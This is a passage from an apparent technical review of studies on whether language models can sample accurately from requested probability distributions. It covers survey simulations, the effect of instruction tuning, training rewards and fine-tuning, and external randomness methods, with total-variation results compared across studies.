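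Their survey experiment is a better test of knowledge because the model has to supply the distribution itself. The experiment used 100 questions from American opinion polls, each with five possible answers. In the usual method, GPT-4o answers each question once for each of 100 personas, which are short descriptions of a person with details such as age, race, income and party. The average TV between the resulting distributions and the real answers was 0.46. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution gave 0.22. With 100 replies and five answers, a perfect sampler averages at most 0.08, so most of the 0.46 is not sampling error.

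Unrepresentative personas don't explain the gap either, because the TV was 0.48 when the personas matched actual respondents. Sampling also doesn't appear to fail only on questions the model knows little about. A question's error when the model described the distribution was almost uncorrelated with its error when the model sampled from it, and even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, describing had a lower error than sampling (0.34 against 0.49).

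A more direct cause is that the individual answers hardly vary. Jang and colleagues repeated each pairing of persona and question 50 times, and 57 percent of the pairs gave the same answer every time. Randomly changing the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona lowered the average TV from 0.46 to 0.36. This could be because shuffling pushes the answers towards an even split, which would lower the TV for any model whose answers hardly vary. In two smaller models, however, the pooled answers ended up closer to the distribution the model itself described than to an even split (TVs of 0.29 and 0.36 for one model, 0.38 and 0.45 for the other).

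How accurate a simulated survey appears can also depend on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulates surveys of security experts. Scores based on JS divergence suggested that the models were close to the human answers, but a chi-square comparison showed large mismatches for most models. The models gave too much probability to rare options, an error that the chi-square statistic penalises much more heavily than JS divergence does.

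### Is post-training the cause?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets, again with 200 calls each.

| Model | Average TV, pretrained | Average TV, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
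| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The pretrained models are already well above the 0.04 that sampling error explains, so post-training amplifies an existing fault. On each of the five targets, the tuned Qwen model matches the score of a model that always gives a single most probable answer. In the one clear exception to the trend, post-training lowered the Llama model's TV on the target (0.7, 0.3) from 0.15 to 0.02, which is within sampling error.

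Further experiments suggest that instruction training itself, rather than extra training in general, increases the distance from the target. OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate stage, had an average TV of 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, mostly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

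In the third experiment, Jang and colleagues gradually moved the weights from the pretrained Qwen2.5 model to the tuned one while keeping the prompt fixed. The average TV rose from 0.198 to 0.459, and to 0.519 when they went 25 percent beyond the tuned weights. The value of 0.459 is lower than the 0.54 in the table, so part of that larger gap may come from a difference in prompt format.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) supports the same conclusion without sampling error, because it measures each model's whole probability distribution over the available numbers. In all 15 usable pairs of models, this distribution was less uniform after instruction tuning. The tuned models most often favoured 3 when choosing from 1 to 5, and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10.

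Jang and colleagues suggest that TV rises because post-training rewards single answers, so a model earns the most by repeating the best one. Their evidence doesn't show which part of post-training raises TV. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the previous one, so the later increases might depend on the earlier training. Mistral's TV more than doubled after tuning that its developers describe as supervised training without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so such reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Jang and colleagues also compared pretrained and tuned versions only for models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

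### Training a model to sample

If post-training worsens sampling, a different reward might improve it. Arabi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 targets from each of six families of distributions: biased coin, binomial, geometric, Poisson, hypergeometric and Zipf (which has a few common outcomes and many rare ones). They trained the model on 16 targets from every family except the hypergeometric, 80 in all, then tested it on the remaining parameter settings and on 100 targets from five families it had not seen in training.

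The results are based on 500 replies per target, or up to 5,000 for new parameter settings. They are reported as excess total variation (TV), which is the measured TV minus a perfect sampler's average. In five of the families, the untrained model correctly identified 90 to 100 percent of the distributions and their parameters, but its median excess TV was between 0.37 and 0.82.

For 27 training targets with at most 12 outcomes, Arabi and colleagues also computed the model's action distribution exactly from its token probabilities. The median TV fell from 0.37 before training to 0.09 afterwards. Neither figure includes sampling error, so the gap before training came from the model's probabilities.

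Their reward for each reply depends on how often the other replies gave the same outcome. Training with it lowered the median excess TV from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets outside the Zipf family. The next table compares this method with supervised training, which directly fits the model's probabilities to the stated ones. The last two rows are scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval), where higher is better.

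| Test | Untrained | Reward for each reply | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess TV, new parameters (without Zipf) | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| Excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| General knowledge | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.482 |
| Following instructions | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.281 |

Supervised training fits familiar kinds of distribution better, but it lowers general knowledge scores by 10 percentage points and instruction-following scores by 23. Training with a reward for each reply leaves both scores almost unchanged. On new families of distributions, this reward training removes 36 percent of the excess TV, but the remaining error is far larger than sampling error.

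The 36 percent improvement on new families was measured with test prompts that listed the possible outcomes, while the training prompts didn't. When Arabi and colleagues retrained the model on prompts that included these lists, the improvement fell to 24 percent. The best method without training achieved a 19 percent improvement, using the right answer to choose the ideal temperature for each target.

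After training, the relative error can also be large even when the TV is low. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041. The TV is only 0.036, but the model still produces heads about eight times as often as it should.

Training worked better on prompts with at most six possible answers. It removed 80 to 92 percent of the excess TV on coloured balls drawn from an urn and on stated opinion distributions, and 61 to 72 percent on a book preference task that the model had not trained on. This version of the training also lowered the general knowledge score by 2.1 points.

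### Why a group's measured TV is a biased reward

A seemingly simpler method is to reward a whole group of replies for having a low measured TV. If every reply got the same reward, the rewards would cancel out, so Arabi and colleagues split 256 replies into four groups of 64 and gave each reply its group's score minus the average of the four scores. They prove that this training lowers the average measured TV of 64 replies, which differs from the TV between the model's action distribution and the target.

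The two differ because measured TV includes sampling error, and a model can reduce its sampling error by randomizing less. The effect is easiest to see with groups of one reply. In the rock, paper and scissors example, a single "rock" has a measured TV of 0.9, a single "paper" 0.8 and a single "scissors" 0.3. A model that always answers scissors scores 0.30 every time, while a perfect sampler averages

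0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.46.

The reward would therefore teach the model to answer scissors on every call.

Larger groups reduce the bias but don't always remove it. In one of the paper's examples, a common action has a target probability of 0.9, and 64 rare actions share the remaining 0.1 equally. In a group of 64 replies, a rare action that appears once has ten times its target frequency. A perfect sampler has an average TV of 0.1056, but a model that always chooses the common action has a TV of exactly 0.1, so it gets a higher average reward than the perfect sampler.

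Arabi and colleagues prove that this bias has a limit. The distribution with the lowest average measured TV is never further from the target than the perfect-sampler baseline for that group size. In their experiment, training with the group reward left the median TV at 0.55, the same as for the untrained model, on the training targets outside the Zipf family. Bias alone probably doesn't explain this failure. The reward is also a weak signal, because all 64 replies in a group get the same reward, whether their outcomes are too frequent or too rare.

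The reward for each reply avoids most of this because it is based on the squared distance between the two distributions, which can be estimated without bias. Subtracting the group's average still slightly favours fewer outcomes. With groups of 64, this shifts the best attainable distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation.

### Fine-tuning twelve models

Baldelli and colleagues tested supervised training on a wider range of models. They used 12 from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on 24 families of mathematical distributions and tested them on 12 others, with 1,000 independent draws per prompt. One version of the training fits the model's next-token probabilities to the target, and the other uses samples from the target as examples.

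Both versions reduced the scaled Wasserstein distance (the distance divided by the width of the target's middle 90 percent) by a median factor of two to four. Sampling error at 1,000 draws is much the same before and after training, so it can't explain the reduction. But the measure is very sensitive to extreme answers. When asked for a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the original GPT-OSS-20B once gave a value of about 10^31, which raised the prompt's scaled distance to 1.4 × 10^28. In TV, it would count as one misplaced reply among about a thousand.

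They also asked each model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Before fine-tuning, the models' TVs ranged from 0.066 to 0.374. A perfect sampler would have a TV of 0.022 if every question were readable. Training on token probabilities lowered the TV of Qwen3-14B from 0.284 to 0.184 but raised that of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.066 to 0.187. The TV of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.166 to 0.061, but the share of its questions that a program could read also fell sharply, so the lower TV comes from a smaller and possibly unusual set of questions.

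The effect on other abilities varied by model, though arithmetic reasoning suffered most consistently. After training on token probabilities, GPT-OSS-20B's combined score for five abilities fell from 0.463 to 0.332, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Supervised training therefore does not always cause the heavy losses that Arabi and colleagues saw in one small model.

### Borrowing randomness from outside

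People who use a model through a commercial interface usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. String Seed of Thought, which has the model write a random string first, brought some models close to a perfect sampler. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapted rejection sampling, an older statistical method in which part of the randomness comes from outside the model.

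Suppose a coin should land heads 70 percent of the time. A program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result together with the target. The model should accept every head and accept tails with probability 3/7, or about 0.43. The program flips again after each rejection. Out of 100 flips, a model that does this correctly accepts about 50 heads and 21 tails, so about 70 percent of the accepted flips are heads.

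The model still has to make a random choice when it sees tails, but an error in that choice has a smaller effect on the result. If the model accepts tails 60 percent of the time instead of 43, the result is heads 62.5 percent of the time instead of 70, so an error of 0.17 in the choice becomes a TV of 0.075. The method still fails if the model never varies its decision. If it always rejects tails, the result is always heads, and if it always accepts them, the result is a fair coin.

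Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each. They report the sum of the TVs, given here as an average per target. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average fell from 0.196 with direct requests to 0.060 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would average about 0.031, so sampling error accounts for only part of the 0.060. The other three models, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, also improved.

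Much of the gain comes from the program's use of a coin flip to choose the candidate. When the program always showed Llama the same candidate, so that the model had to supply all the randomness, the average TV was 0.117, compared with 0.060 for the full method. Better arithmetic doesn't explain the gain, because Llama often computed the acceptance probability incorrectly, and instructions that corrected the formula made the full method slightly worse, raising its average TV to 0.073.

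Foster gave the six models a tool that returns a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the models didn't have to supply any randomness themselves. To choose an action with probability 0.25, a model can request a number and choose the action if the number is below 0.25. The table gives the average TV over the nine targets, with reasoning on.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
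|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.168 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.187 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.155 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.176 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.184 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.187 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

With the tool, all six averages are within about one standard deviation of a perfect sampler's. The models used the tool for nearly every decision because the prompt told them which probabilities to follow. Yang and Zhang also mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 sampled correctly when the request explicitly asked for code.

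In the matching game, where the prompt gives no probabilities, some models often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions in the symmetric version but in only 7 percent when the matcher's prize was higher. Its average TV from the equilibrium was 0.19, while exact play would have given about 0.01. Haiku used the tool almost every time, and its TV was 0.022, close to the 0.019 expected from exact play with its smaller number of replies.

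Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain from the models' remaining errors. He chose the opponent's best action using half of each prompt's replies and calculated its payoff on the other half, so chance patterns in the first half didn't count as profit. With the tool available, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than at equilibrium against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

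### Which results can be compared?

The last column of this table gives the average for a perfect sampler with the same targets and number of replies. That average is zero for excess TV and for exact probabilities.

| Study and models | Targets | Replies per target | Measure | Result | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Zhang: Gemini 2.5 Pro | One coin, 0.45 | 100 | TV | 0.43 | 0.04 |
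| Foster: Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Nine two-way choices | 120 | Mean TV | 0.155 to 0.187; with tool 0.021 to 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Foster: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 | Nine two-way choices | 480 | Mean TV | 0.176 to 0.187; with tool 0.009 to 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Jang and colleagues: GPT-4o | Five choices among 2 to 5 options | 200 | Mean TV | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Jang and colleagues: GPT-4o | 100 survey questions, 5 answers | 100 | Mean TV | 0.46 | At most 0.08 |
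| Arabi and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 targets from new families | 500 | Median excess TV | 0.589; trained 0.376 | 0 |
| Arabi and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 targets, up to 12 outcomes | None (exact) | Median TV | 0.37; trained 0.09 | 0 |
| Baldelli and colleagues: 12 models | Answer position, 4 options | Up to 1,000 | TV | 0.066 to 0.374 before training | 0.022 |
| Xiao and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B | 101 coins, 0 to 1 | 100 | Mean TV | 0.196; with rejection 0.060 | 0.031 |

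Every result in the table obtained without training or outside randomness is well above what sampling error explains. But the gaps can't be ranked across rows. GPT-4o's 0.52 is almost three times GPT-6 Luna's 0.187, yet both models nearly always gave a most probable answer. A model that always gives a most probable answer averages 0.54 on the targets used by Jang and colleagues and 0.21 on Foster's, because Foster's have only two actions and include very unequal probabilities.

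The number of replies matters most for small values. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 0.030 with the tool is compatible with perfect sampling at 120 replies per target, but would be clear evidence of an error at 5,000. Excess TV can't be compared with ordinary TV without adding the baseline back, and medians can't be compared with means. The Wasserstein distances of Baldelli and colleagues, and the pass rates of UnpredictaBench and of Zhao and colleagues, can't be converted into TV.

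Comparisons within one study are safer, because the targets and the number of replies stay the same. Yang and Zhang's results are also roughly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, since both studies cover coin biases from 0 to 1 with 100 calls per target. Llama-3.1-70B's average TV of 0.196 corresponds to an S of about 0.78, so its direct answers were somewhat less step-like than those of the models Yang and Zhang tested, which formed near-perfect steps.
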